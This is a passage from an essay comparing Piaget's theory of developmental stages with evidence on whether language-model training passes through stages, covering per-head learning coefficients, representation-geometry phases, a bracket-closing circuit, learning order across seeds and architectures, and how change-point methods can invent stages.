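Children do not master the tasks of one supposed stage together either. They pass the test with the row of chips about three years before the one with the roses and tulips, in a stage that lasts roughly five years. This gap is a problem for Piaget because his theory gave a reason why these abilities should develop together. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a model should learn all 67 kinds of grammar together, so it is less of a problem if the model learns them at different times.

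The closest parallel to the clay test is a set of tasks known to use the same structure. Baherwani and colleagues found such a case when they gave the 410-million-parameter models several examples of copying instead of one. The models solved different examples at different points in training, even though the 16 most important heads for one example overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as chance would predict. The examples shared much of their structure in most of the seven seeds, but in one seed the overlap was hardly above chance.

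Knowledge of facts shows a similar lag. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested when a model could retrieve the same facts in six different tasks, such as completing a sentence, answering an open question and choosing from several options. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000 and at multiple choice by step 99,000, but at a negated form of multiple choice only by step 868,000. To allow for these differences, the study checked whether a fact already available in one task was available in another by the expected step. This was true for 32% of facts in sentence completion and 72% in multiple choice, with the other tasks in between. A model that can retrieve a fact in one task therefore often cannot yet retrieve it in another, even when it is competent at both.

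Baherwani and colleagues suggest an explanation for the copying examples. A network may first learn how to copy, then learn to recognise different occasions for copying at different times. A child might likewise understand that reshaping clay leaves its amount the same, but not yet see that the same reasoning applies to its weight. If so, a lag between tasks does not disprove a shared structure in either case. But the behaviours still fail the criterion of concurrence, because the structure only makes them possible and something else determines when each one appears.

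## Whether layers, heads and other components change as one system

Piaget thought that the skills of a stage form an organised whole. For example, he thought a child's idea of number grows out of sorting and ordering. The counterpart in a network would be a set of components that change together because they depend on one another.

It is much easier to show that a network's components change together than to show why. They may depend on one another, or something they share may change them all. If they depend on one another, removing one should disrupt the change in the others, whereas with a shared cause the others should still change. Possible shared causes include the loss function, the training data and the learning-rate schedule, which is the researchers' plan for making the gradient steps larger or smaller over the run. Larger steps make every component change faster, whether or not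 the components affect one another.

Some parts of networks clearly depend on others. An induction head needs a previous-token head, and copying in Pythia needed two heads to attend to the right places at once. In the regression network, scaling weights shrank first at the output and then in earlier layers, which may be another case. Structural coherence requires such dependence among many more than two components.

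### Sixteen heads measured separately

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their small language model using one LLC for the whole network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the same model head by head. To get the refined LLC of a head, they let the estimator's random walk change only that head's weights and held all the others fixed. If *V*(ε) is the volume of settings of those weights that raise the loss by less than ε, the refined LLC is

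λ = −log₂ [*V*(ε/2) / *V*(ε)] for very small ε.

If λ is 3, for example, halving the permitted rise in loss reduces the volume to one eighth. The team could also calculate the loss on other data, such as computer code, to see how much a head's weights matter for that kind of text.

The model has two layers of eight heads each. By the end of training, two heads were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one attended to the current token. The other eleven mostly stored common token sequences, which the researchers call multigrams. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the heads by their curves alone produced groups that largely matched these types, although the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

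The separate curves do not fit neatly into the whole-model spans. The two induction heads developed several thousand steps apart, which the team confirmed by disabling each head and tracking the in-context learning that remained. LM4, the span in which induction heads form, lasted only 8,500 steps, so the gap was too large for the two heads to have developed as a unit.

LM3, the period in which the whole model's LLC falls, is even less secure as a stage. Hoogland and colleagues found this fall with all five of their seeds, but when Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way, it did not occur in some runs. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads, however, began to fall after LM2 in every run. The change in these heads was therefore more consistent than the whole-model stage that is supposed to contain it, perhaps because opposite changes in other components can cancel it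 out in the whole model's LLC.

Parts that depend on one another need not change in the same direction. To track what the heads stored about simple sequences, the team measured their refined LLCs on the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only such sequences. During LM3, this measure began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer but rose for heads in the second. During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads took more of their input from the output of the first-layer ones, and the strengths of these links rose together. Some functions also moved between layers. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helped to predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead.

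The researchers tested this dependence on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets. They blocked only what this head received from the first-layer multigram heads. The block made the head's predictions on nested brackets worse, starting at about the point in training when the first-layer heads seemed, by the other measures, to be changing roles. By the end of training, the block had little effect on brackets without nesting. This is good evidence that a group of heads reorganised into a system with a division of labour, though it covers at most eleven of the network's sixteen heads.

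### The same phases at every depth

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li and colleagues looked for a pattern in the network as a whole. They ran thousands of texts through a model, recorded the internal vector at the last token of each text, and measured how widely these vectors spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of their variance along the *i*th main direction, then

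RankMe = exp(−∑ᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

RankMe is *k* when the variance is spread equally over *k* directions, and 1.38 when one direction has 90% of the variance and a second has 10%. A companion measure, α-ReQ, is the exponent α in the power law *i*^−α that describes how fast the variance declines from one direction to the next.

The team found the same three phases in OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and in Pythia models with up to 12 billion:

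- **Warmup:** the vectors quickly collapse onto a few directions.
- **Entropy-seeking:** they spread out again, and RankMe doubles or triples.
- **Compression-seeking:** the variance becomes concentrated in the main directions once more.

In the Pythia models, the intermediate layers went through the same phases as the last layer, which the researchers take as a sign that the whole network was changing. The match between the models' predictions and the frequencies of short phrases peaked near the end of the second phase, and most of the improvement on a trivia test came in the third.

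This agreement between layers is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive, so the vectors at neighbouring layers have much in common by design. A stricter test would apply RankMe to what each layer adds.

There are also good candidates for a common cause. The warmup phase coincides with the scheduled rise in the learning rate. For the later phases, the team built a toy model with only a linear map from inputs to features and a linear classifier. It went through all three phases when some tokens were more frequent than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, the third phase disappeared. When the team replaced the usual loss with squared error, the features spread out until they levelled off.

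The toy model's two layers affect each other, but it has no specialised heads and no deep stack of layers that must coordinate. The training loss, the token frequencies and a shortage of dimensions are enough to produce the phases. In Tülu, a model that researchers trained further after pretraining, the direction of change also depended on the training objective. RankMe rose while Tülu learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell while it learned from rewards for answers that a program could check. The phases may well be real, but a cause that acts on all layers at once explains them at least as well as dependence between layers does. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

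### A circuit for closing brackets

Knowing what the components do helps to separate dependence from a shared trend, so Ji and colleagues began by working out how Pythia-1B closes brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". When a closing bracket came next, the model's top prediction was correct about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too, and it ranked the correct bracket first among the four closing brackets 86% of the time.

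Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The team assigned 26 of these 144 components to a circuit with five "stages". Here the word means steps in a calculation that the model carries out each time it reads a string, and not periods of training:

1. Identify the current bracket.
2. Update a record of which brackets are still open.
3. Read the type of the most recent open bracket.
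4. Find the closing bracket that matches it.
5. Produce the final prediction.

In the finished model, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. When the team removed the record of open brackets from the outputs of the components that write it, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61% to 15%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%. But components can work together in a finished model without having developed together. To study their development, the researchers needed to measure each component at every checkpoint, and they found the usual LLC estimator unsuitable for this.

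### When sampling moves the weights too far

The estimator pulls its random walk back towards the checkpoint because the LLC describes only the immediate neighbourhood. In Pythia-1B, the pull was too weak to keep the walk there. With standard settings, the weights typically ended up at a distance from their starting point of about three times their usual size, or seven times with larger steps. Ji and colleagues set limits on how far the predictions could change before a walk counted as having left the neighbourhood, and all 48 walks ended outside those limits.

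With the smaller steps, at least 21 of 24 LLC estimates were negative, which a true LLC can never be. The walk had in effect trained the model further on the test strings, so the average loss was lower than at the start.

Strengthening the pull would not solve the problem. The team calculated that keeping the weights within about 5% of their usual size would take a pull about 7,000 times stronger than the standard one. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on where the walk goes, so the samples come from the prior, the distribution that the pull and the random nudges would produce by themselves.

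The problem is easiest to see in a single direction along which the loss rises as a square. This direction should add ½ to the LLC, however steep the rise. The estimator gives

½ · *s* / (1 + *s*),

where *s* is the strength with which the loss confines the walk, relative to the pull.

| *s* | Estimated contribution | True contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

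When the pull dominates, the estimate is proportional to the steepness of the loss, which should not affect the LLC. A weaker pull corrects this but lets the walk leave the neighbourhood, and there is no obvious setting in between. When the team calculated the estimate directly from the curvature, giving the loss ten times more weight made the estimate about four times as large, with no sign of levelling off over the relevant range. The result therefore depends on the scale the researcher chooses.

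This is a serious problem for using the LLC to divide large models' training into stages. In a separate series of estimates with an even weaker pull, the walk ruined the finished model. Its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability. If the walk raises every checkpoint's loss to about the same level, the estimate is a constant minus the checkpoint's original loss. Across all 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the whole-model estimate and the loss was −0.99, although this explanation worked much less well after step 2,000. If the estimate only inverts the loss curve, it cannot reveal stages that the loss curve doesn't already show. The smooth rise that Urdshals and colleagues found in the larger Pythia models is therefore hard to count as evidence for or against stages without knowing how far their walks moved.

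The objection applies less directly to the small language model, because its LLC did not always rise as its loss fell. During LM3, both fell. The exact boundaries are less certain. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on the loss from 23 to 30, the LLC began to fall about 1,000 steps earlier on some datasets and flattened out on others. They attribute these shifts mainly to the new setting rather than to the data.

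### A trend that 144 components share

Ji and colleagues instead shifted each component's weights by small random amounts and checked that the predictions stayed close to the originals. If *r* is the size of the shift relative to the weights, the average change in the predictions is about *r*²*A*, where *A* is half the trace of a matrix called the Fisher information. *A* measures steepness, or how sensitive the predictions are to the component's weights, so it does not test the LLC itself.

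They also measured each component's causal effect, or how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. They then asked whether sensitivity and causal effect change at the same times, after allowing for changes in the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Change in a component's sensitivity compared with | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Change in its own causal effect | 0.51 |
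| Change in the median causal effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Change in the causal effect of a random other component | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.51 shows that the geometry of the loss is related to how the network works, and it was positive for 97% of the components. But a component's sensitivity followed the typical component's causal effect almost as closely as it followed its own. The correlation with a random component's causal effect is lower, probably because a single component's curve is noisier than a median. Part of the relationship is still specific to each component, since 82% of them had a sensitivity that matched their own causal effect better than most others'. The correlation was only slightly higher in the circuit, with a median of 0.56 for its 26 components and 0.49 for the rest.

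The sensitivity curves themselves were even more alike. Sensitivity fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late. The median correlation between two components' curves was 0.91 for sensitivity, compared with 0.47 for causal effects. A correlation of 0.91 does not show that the components depend on each other, because any two curves would also correlate at 0.91 if a common cause produced 91% of the variation in every curve.

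To find out where the changes came from, the team built hybrid networks from 28 of the checkpoints. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they divided the weights into three groups: a component's own weights, those in earlier layers, and the rest. They then took each group from either the older or the newer checkpoint, testing all eight combinations. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its sensitivity, earlier layers for 35%, and the remaining weights, mostly in later layers, for 44%. During the late rise, changes in a typical component's own weights would have lowered its sensitivity, but changes in earlier layers more than offset this.

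The components therefore affect one another, since a change in one part of the network alters the sensitivity of another. But the same result makes the shared trend weaker evidence that the components change together. If a few early layers change, they alter the input to every later component, so all the later sensitivities can move together even if the later components themselves have hardly changed. The hybrids are also imperfect evidence, because parts from different checkpoints do not fit together exactly, and the mismatch changed the loss by up to 0.2.

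I would therefore count the shared trend as weak evidence for structural coherence.

Interdependent parts would produce this pattern, but so would a common cause or a change in a few early layers. Freezing one component partway through training would be a better test of interdependence. If the others then failed to develop, or developed much later, that would show that they depend on it.

Ji and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the LLC. It counts the directions in which the loss is steep enough to constrain a component's weights. Changes in this count were more specific to each component, with a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and 0.13 with the typical effect. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Their influence grew mainly along directions that the loss already constrained, much as *u*² + *v*² might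 become 100*u*² + 100*v*², which is steeper in the same two directions. A count of directions can therefore miss that a mechanism has grown stronger after forming.

All these results come from one model and one artificial task. When the sampler stayed close to the checkpoint, components of the finished model with higher LLC estimates also tended to have larger causal effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

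### Eight heads that can replace one another

Removing components separately and together gives more direct evidence of how they depend on one another. If two components form a chain, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so the separate drops in performance add up to more than the joint drop. If they work independently, the separate drops add up to about the joint drop. If each can replace the other, the separate drops are small and the joint drop is large.

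Ji and colleagues did this with the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B. They measured how much higher the model scored the correct closing bracket than a wrong one, and how much of this difference disappeared.

| Training step | Lead lost when all eight are removed | Sum of the eight separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
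| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the model still worked with any one of the eight heads removed, but not with all eight removed. By the end of training, the losses from removing each head separately nearly added up to the loss from removing them all together, so the heads had become much less interchangeable. The intact model's lead was almost the same at both points, 3.55 and 3.54, so comparing those two scores would not reveal this reorganisation.

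The components in the circuit also changed. On a simpler version of the task with two types of bracket, the team's search at step 1,000 needed 24 components to recover 80% of the lead, but only 13 at the end of training. One head in the eighth layer helped at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it. The bracket circuit does behave like a system, but its parts start and stop contributing at different times, and it makes up less than a fifth of the network's components.

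## Whether stages come in the same order in every run

Piaget called a constant order the "minimum programme" for establishing that stages exist. He allowed the age at each stage to vary, because surroundings can make an ability appear earlier or later. But if children everywhere acquire the same abilities in the same order, the order presumably comes from the children and not from what they were taught. Tanner, who studied children's physical growth, considered this a powerful argument for mental stages and for their basis in the nervous system.

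Brainerd objected that some orders could not have turned out differently. If skill B consists of skill A plus something more, every valid test of B also tests A, so no child can have B without A. Brainerd called such an order a measurement sequence. For example, multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so children everywhere learn to add before they learn to multiply. If a researcher found a child who could multiply but not add, the sensible conclusion would be that one of the tests had gone wrong. Psychologists therefore don't need to explain why multiplication comes second, though they still need to explain why children learn it at all.

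Many of Piaget's sequences have this form. In his account of number, a child first learns to pair off the items in two rows, and later learns that the pairing still holds after someone spreads one row out. The later skill includes the earlier one. Even the lag between amount and weight in the clay test may be partly a measurement sequence, since the weight test uses the same balls of clay and also requires the child to understand a pan balance. Brainerd thought enough of Piaget's sequences were like this to make a universal order poor evidence for stages, though he did not think all of them were.

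### The order of skills and the order of stages

A network could learn a hundred skills in the same order in every run, at evenly spaced times, without passing through stages. The linear network learns its patterns from strongest to weakest whenever the patterns all start from the same value, and its learning follows a smooth equation throughout. A stable order of skills is therefore compatible with all three views of training.

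The order of stages is harder to test, because researchers have to recognise each stage by something other than when it occurs. If they number the spans of every run from one to five, the first will always come before the second. Brainerd noticed a similar problem in Piaget's wording, which suggested checking the order of the stages themselves. Researchers who did that would be assuming, before they had collected any data, that the stages exist.

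Researchers know what develops in each of the small language model's spans, and the first four recurred with all five seeds. Part of their order arises because an induction head can't work without a previous-token head, so previous-token heads have to start forming first. This dependence is a fact about how the network works, which researchers can check by intervening, and not a consequence of definitions like the order of adding and multiplying. But a prerequisite linking two components is much less than a stage is supposed to be.

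### From single words to longer phrases

The broadest evidence for a common order comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on one of two large collections of text. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending back to earlier words.

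They compared each checkpoint's predictions with *n*-gram probabilities, which depend only on the last few words. The 1-gram probability of "tea" is its frequency in the training data, its 2-gram probability is how often it follows "of", and its 3-gram probability is how often it follows "cup of". They calculated these probabilities for *n* from 1 to 5, for about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

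In every kind of model, the predictions most closely resembled 1-grams first, then 2-grams, then 3-grams, and so on. The order hardly varied between seeds. The small language model followed the same order, learning token pairs in LM1 and sequences of three or four tokens in LM2.

The agreement between architectures covers only early training, because the team trained the Mamba and RWKV models for just 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion tokens for the Pythia models. The comparison across sizes involves only transformers, because the Mamba and RWKV models all had between 130 and 170 million parameters.

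Is this a measurement sequence? In part it is, because 2-gram probabilities are averages of 3-gram probabilities:

P(*c* | *b*) = ∑ₐ P(*a* | *b*) · P(*c* | *a*, *b*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are three consecutive words. A network that has all the 3-grams right must also have the 2-grams right, so it can't master 3-grams first. But it could learn both at once. If it did, its predictions would not pass through a period of resembling 2-grams and then move away from them, which is what Michaelov and colleagues observed. That period is a real finding about training, and no definition forces it.

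However, frequency could explain why networks learn shorter phrases before longer ones. Every occurrence of "cup of tea" contains "of tea", so a network gets at least as many examples of the shorter phrase, and usually far more. This is true of any text in any language, so different networks should learn in roughly this order whether or not they have stages.

The phases also overlap. While the predictions move towards 3-grams, they are already moving away from 1-grams and 2-grams, and they move further away in larger models. The peaks come in a fixed order, but a peak marks only the point at which the predictions most resemble n-grams of one length, not a switch from one way of predicting to another.

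### Ninety-one tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* introduces 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. The researchers recorded when each skill appeared during training in models from four families, including two models trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text. They then ranked the tasks in the order each model learned them and correlated the rankings for every pair of models.

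With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came early, followed by capitalizing letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. The paper's text mentions nine models, but its 45 pairs require ten, and the correlation table includes a Pythia model missing from the text. The follow-up comparisons do use nine models, which gives 36 pairs.

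| How the researchers dated a skill | Pairs of models | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint above 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| First checkpoint above 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| First checkpoint at half of the model's best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| First checkpoint at 80% of the model's best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

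The agreement drops sharply in the last two rows, where the threshold depends on each model's own best score. The researchers consider those thresholds misleading. For example, a weak model that never gets more than 10% of answers right on a task reaches half of its best score at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. The objection is fair, but fixed thresholds have a problem too.

With a fixed threshold, some tasks never count as learned, and the researchers put all of these together at the end of the ranking. If two models failed to learn the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69, because both rankings put the same 30 tasks last. Models can therefore have a high correlation because they fail to learn the same tasks, even if they learn the rest in different orders. Correlating only the tasks that both models learned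 would test whether they learn those tasks in the same order.

All-or-nothing scoring adds to the agreement as well, because it delays the tasks with long answers in every model.

#### Composite tasks

The researchers also predicted that a composite task would emerge no earlier than its components. One composite task is turning "run" into "RUNNING", which combines adding "-ing" with changing to capitals. Of 76 comparisons, 54 were in the predicted order. In 19 the composite emerged before one of its components, and in 3 it emerged before both. The researchers do not explain how 38 composites produced 76 comparisons.

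The predicted order held in 54 of 76 comparisons, or 71%, well above the one third expected by chance for a composite with two components. That figure may be inflated, because ties counted as being in order, and composites that ended with spelling a word backwards, about a third of all composites, usually scored zero throughout training. If these composites supplied 25 of the 76 comparisons, and all 25 counted as in order because the models never learned the task, the predicted order held in only 29 of the other 51, or 57%.

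Brainerd's objection applies to these results. A model that answers "RUNNING" has produced the "-ing" form and used capitals, so it should be able to do both separately. Finding that the components come first is mostly a check that the tests work. By the same reasoning, we should suspect the tests when the order is inverted. All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved giving a first letter. The simple version of this task used a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words. The composites therefore didn't strictly contain the simple test, and may have been easier.

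The objection does not apply to comparisons between tasks that do not contain each other. A model could in principle learn to translate "hello" into French before it learned the plural of "child", or learn capital cities before it learned to copy strings. Models tend to learn such tasks in the same order, which is more informative than the results for composites. But the reported correlations mix both kinds of comparison. A correlation for the 53 simple tasks alone would better measure how much of the shared order remains without the built-in sequences.

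### What a different seed changes

Models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) kept the design and the collection of text fixed. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, so each size has ten seeds including the original. Each seed changed both the starting parameters and how the text was shuffled into batches.

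The 50 runs followed similar courses. Probes for grammatical and other linguistic information began to improve at around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues call this span the initial learning phase, and the span from step 10,000 to step 100,000 the critical learning phase. Only two runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had suddenly spiked during training.

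However, the models did not always develop in the same way over the same training steps. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, all the models except the largest lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the smallest lost the most. If a stage has its own organisation, a period in which one model improves and another gets worse counts as the same stage only if the two models have something else in common during it.

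The runs' individual answers also became less alike. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, versions of the same model agreed at about 0.7 around step 1,000, but only at about 0.5 from step 10,000 on. So runs can follow the same overall course but differ in which answers they get right. This fits the earlier finding that the same skill can appear at very different times in models that differ only in their seeds.

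Because each seed changed two things, these runs can't show which one mattered. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used additional runs of the 160-million-parameter model that separate them. Three runs differed only in their starting parameters and three only in the order of the data. The team defined the influence of the texts used in one training step as

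|*w*_final − *w*ₜ|² − |*w*_final − *w*ₜ₊₁|²,

which is how much closer the step brought the parameters to their final values. Public runs do not include the parameters at every step, so the team used the saved checkpoints to estimate how much individual texts had contributed. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later.

This shift from literature to science was highly consistent when only the starting parameters changed, and somewhat less consistent when only the data order changed. Data order may therefore matter more than starting parameters. But there were only three runs of each kind, and the measure tracks the influence of texts, not the order of skills. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured how much each text helped the model predict a particular subject, the shift did not consistently appear.

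None of these runs tests the effect of frequency, because shuffling the training text changes when a model sees each word but not how common the word is. If models learn common things first, the order of learning should stay the same when the seed changes, and researchers find that it does.

### Stages that go missing

The closest thing to a test of stage order comes from a network small enough for researchers to recognise its organisation directly. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The standard version has two attention heads, each of which finds the next larger number in the list and copies it to the output.

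The network learned to sort within about a hundred steps. For a while after that, its two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell. When the lists contained numbers that were closer together, the heads then changed roles, so that one copied every number and the other slightly weakened the copying signal. This weakening, called copy suppression, meant that the network assigned higher probability to its correct answers.

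None of these arrangements contains another, and two heads could in principle divide the numbers from the start, so a fixed order would not be a measurement sequence. Urdshals and Urdshals then varied the network, in some versions removing weight decay or layer normalisation (a step that rescales a network's internal signals).

| Version of the network | What followed |
|---|---|
| Standard, two heads | Overlap, then division of the numbers |
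| Two heads, numbers closer together | Overlap, division, then copy suppression |
| One head | No overlap or division possible |
| Three heads | Overlap, division, then copy suppression by the third head |
| Four heads | Overlap, then division and copy suppression together; two heads later overlap again |
| No weight decay | Overlap, then a less tidy division |
| No layer normalisation | A simple pattern that sorts poorly, then division, with no overlap stage |

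Overlap usually came before division, with or without weight decay. But a network without layer normalisation reached division without going through overlap, so overlap is not a prerequisite. In a network with four heads, two of them went back to handling similar numbers after about 87,000 steps, so the sequence does not always run in one direction. The team checked only three seeds of the standard network and did not test systematically for differences between seeds.

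Another experiment found an order that was harder to reverse. A network that had divided the numbers switched to copy suppression when the researchers trained it further on lists with closer numbers, but a network that used copy suppression did not switch back when they trained it on the standard lists. The team suggests that this is partly because copy suppression has a considerably lower LLC, and that a head can smoothly give up its share of the numbers but can't regain it as easily. This gives some support to a one-way sequence, but only between these two arrangements and for these changes of data.

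Piaget held that a child's surroundings can change how quickly the child moves through the stages, but not their order. In the sorting network, whether the last arrangement appears depends on the spacing of the numbers, and changing the network's design can remove an earlier arrangement. The network's stages therefore have a common order, but not the invariant order that Piaget required.

### Replaying one model's path on another

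If larger models need to acquire skills in the same order as smaller ones, imposing a different order should make learning harder. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*. They trained Pythia models on five academic subjects, including mathematics, history and law, until the models reached a target in each.

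A program chose the mixture of training data for each round. If ℓ₀ is the loss on a subject at the start and ℓ the loss now, the model's score is ℓ₀/ℓ, so a score of 2 means that the loss has halved. The program gave more data to subjects that were further below their targets. The researchers recorded the sequence of mixtures that it chose for a model with 70 million parameters, and then used the same sequence to train eight runs of a model with 12 billion. They also tried altered versions:

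| Data given to the larger model | Runs that reached every target | Training rounds saved |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded sequence | 8 of 8 | 60% |
| Its average mixture, throughout | 8 of 8 | 10% |
| The sequence in reverse | 8 of 8 | 6% |
| The sequence in random order | 6 of 8 | – |
| Only the weakest subject at each point, in order | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Only the weakest subject at each point, in reverse | 8 of 8 | −11% |

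The savings are measured against a baseline that gives every subject an equal share. The recorded, reversed and shuffled sequences contain the same mixtures, so the difference between them comes from order alone. Neither mathematics nor history contains the other, so this is not a measurement sequence either.

But Choi and colleagues replayed a teaching plan, not the order in which a model learns from ordinary text. The program had fitted that plan to the small model's weaknesses, and the benefit of working on those weaknesses in that order transferred. The model also had to meet all the targets at the same time, so its performance on a subject it studied early could decline before it was ready on the others. This may be one reason order mattered.

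The reversed sequence is the more telling result for the question of stages, because it suggests that the recorded order is efficient but not the only one possible. Reversing the order made training much slower, but all eight runs still reached every target. In a similar experiment with simple reasoning tasks, six of eight runs did so within the permitted number of rounds. A child who needed one stage to enter the next could not go through them in reverse, even slowly.

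### Prerequisites, frequency or stages

A network could learn skills in the same order in every run because some skills depend on others, because some are more common in the training data, or because training has stages. Changing the data should affect the order differently in each case. If one skill depends on another, those two should keep their order when the data changes, though unrelated skills may switch. If frequency sets the order, making a later skill more common should make the network learn it earlier. If there are stages, the network should learn every skill in an earlier stage before any skill in a later one, even when the skills don't depend on each other, and changing their frequencies should not reverse that order.

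The evidence for prerequisites is direct. BERT did not develop its usual grammatical abilities when researchers suppressed the attention pattern that normally precedes them. The best evidence for frequency is the experiment by Minniti and colleagues. Once composite tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before the simple tasks they contained. That result also shows that Brainerd's objection applies less strictly to some networks than to children. A child who multiplies by adding can add, but a network may answer a combined question without being able to answer its parts separately.

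No experiment so far shows the third pattern. Frequency would produce the shared order of *n*-grams, and much of the order of the 91 tasks could come from frequency, difficulty and the way the composites were built. The sorting network has recognisable arrangements, but it can skip one. So although a stable order is good evidence that training is not haphazard, it does little to show that training has stages.

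A more decisive experiment would take two groups of skills that models normally learn one after the other, such as plurals and then translation, and make the later group far more common in the training text. If frequency determines the order, models should learn translation before plurals. If plurals belong to an earlier stage that translation requires, models should still learn them first, along with the other skills of that stage.

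## Whether segmentation methods find stages or impose them

Researchers can compare the order of stages across runs only after deciding where each stage begins and ends. Some place the boundaries where a curve levels off, as Hoogland and colleagues did with the LLC. Others use a change-point algorithm, which searches for the best-fitting division of a curve, or a statistical model that assigns every checkpoint to one of a few hidden states. Still others mark the boundaries by eye. Any of these methods can divide a run into several spans even if the network changed steadily.

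### Dividing a straight line

In its simplest form, a change-point algorithm treats a curve as a series of flat steps. For any choice of breaks, it calculates the mean of each segment and adds up the squared distances of the points from their segment's mean. More breaks always allow a closer fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each break and looks for the lowest total:

∑ (*y*ₜ − mean of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks.

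Binary segmentation finds an approximate solution by splitting the series at the best single point, then splitting each part the same way until no further split improves the fit by more than the penalty. PELT ("pruned exact linear time") finds the exact minimum and reduces computation by discarding candidates that can never be part of it.

Suppose the curve is a straight ramp with no steps. If it is cut into *K* equal pieces, each piece covers 1/*K* of the rise, so the variance within it is 1/*K*² of the total. One break therefore explains 75% of the variance, two explain 89% and three explain 94%. A researcher who judged the division by its fit would conclude that four stages described the run very well.

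The penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose the ramp rises by ten times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and the penalty for each break is 2 ln *n* times the noise variance, a common choice for *n* checkpoints. The table compares the ramp with a curve that makes one real jump of the same size.

| Checkpoints | Segments found in the ramp | Segments found in the single jump |
|---|---|---|
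| 100 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 2 |

When a curve is a steady slope, taking more measurements makes the algorithm divide it into more false segments, because it can then detect smaller differences between neighbouring stretches. A researcher can check for this by keeping only every tenth checkpoint and running the algorithm again. If the number of segments falls by about half, the curve was probably a steady slope.

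Fitting sloped lines instead of flat steps would remove the breaks from a steady ramp, but the algorithm would still divide a smooth bend. Whatever shape the segments have, the search compares only different ways of dividing the data, unless the researcher adds a smooth curve as an alternative.

### Change points in the middle of the list

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The index measures how abruptly linguistic information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, becomes readable from one layer to the next. In the model with 410 million parameters, PELT placed a change point at step 256. The average index was 39.6 before that step and 66.0 after. Rahbar interprets this increase as a phase transition that precedes the formation of induction heads.

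The checkpoints are very unevenly spaced. The first five are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the last two are at steps 64,000 and 143,000. Step 256 comes less than 0.2% of the way through training, but it is the middle one of the 19 checkpoints. An algorithm that treats the checkpoints as evenly spaced would split a steady rise there. A break at step 256 therefore doesn't show by itself whether the index rose steadily or jumped.

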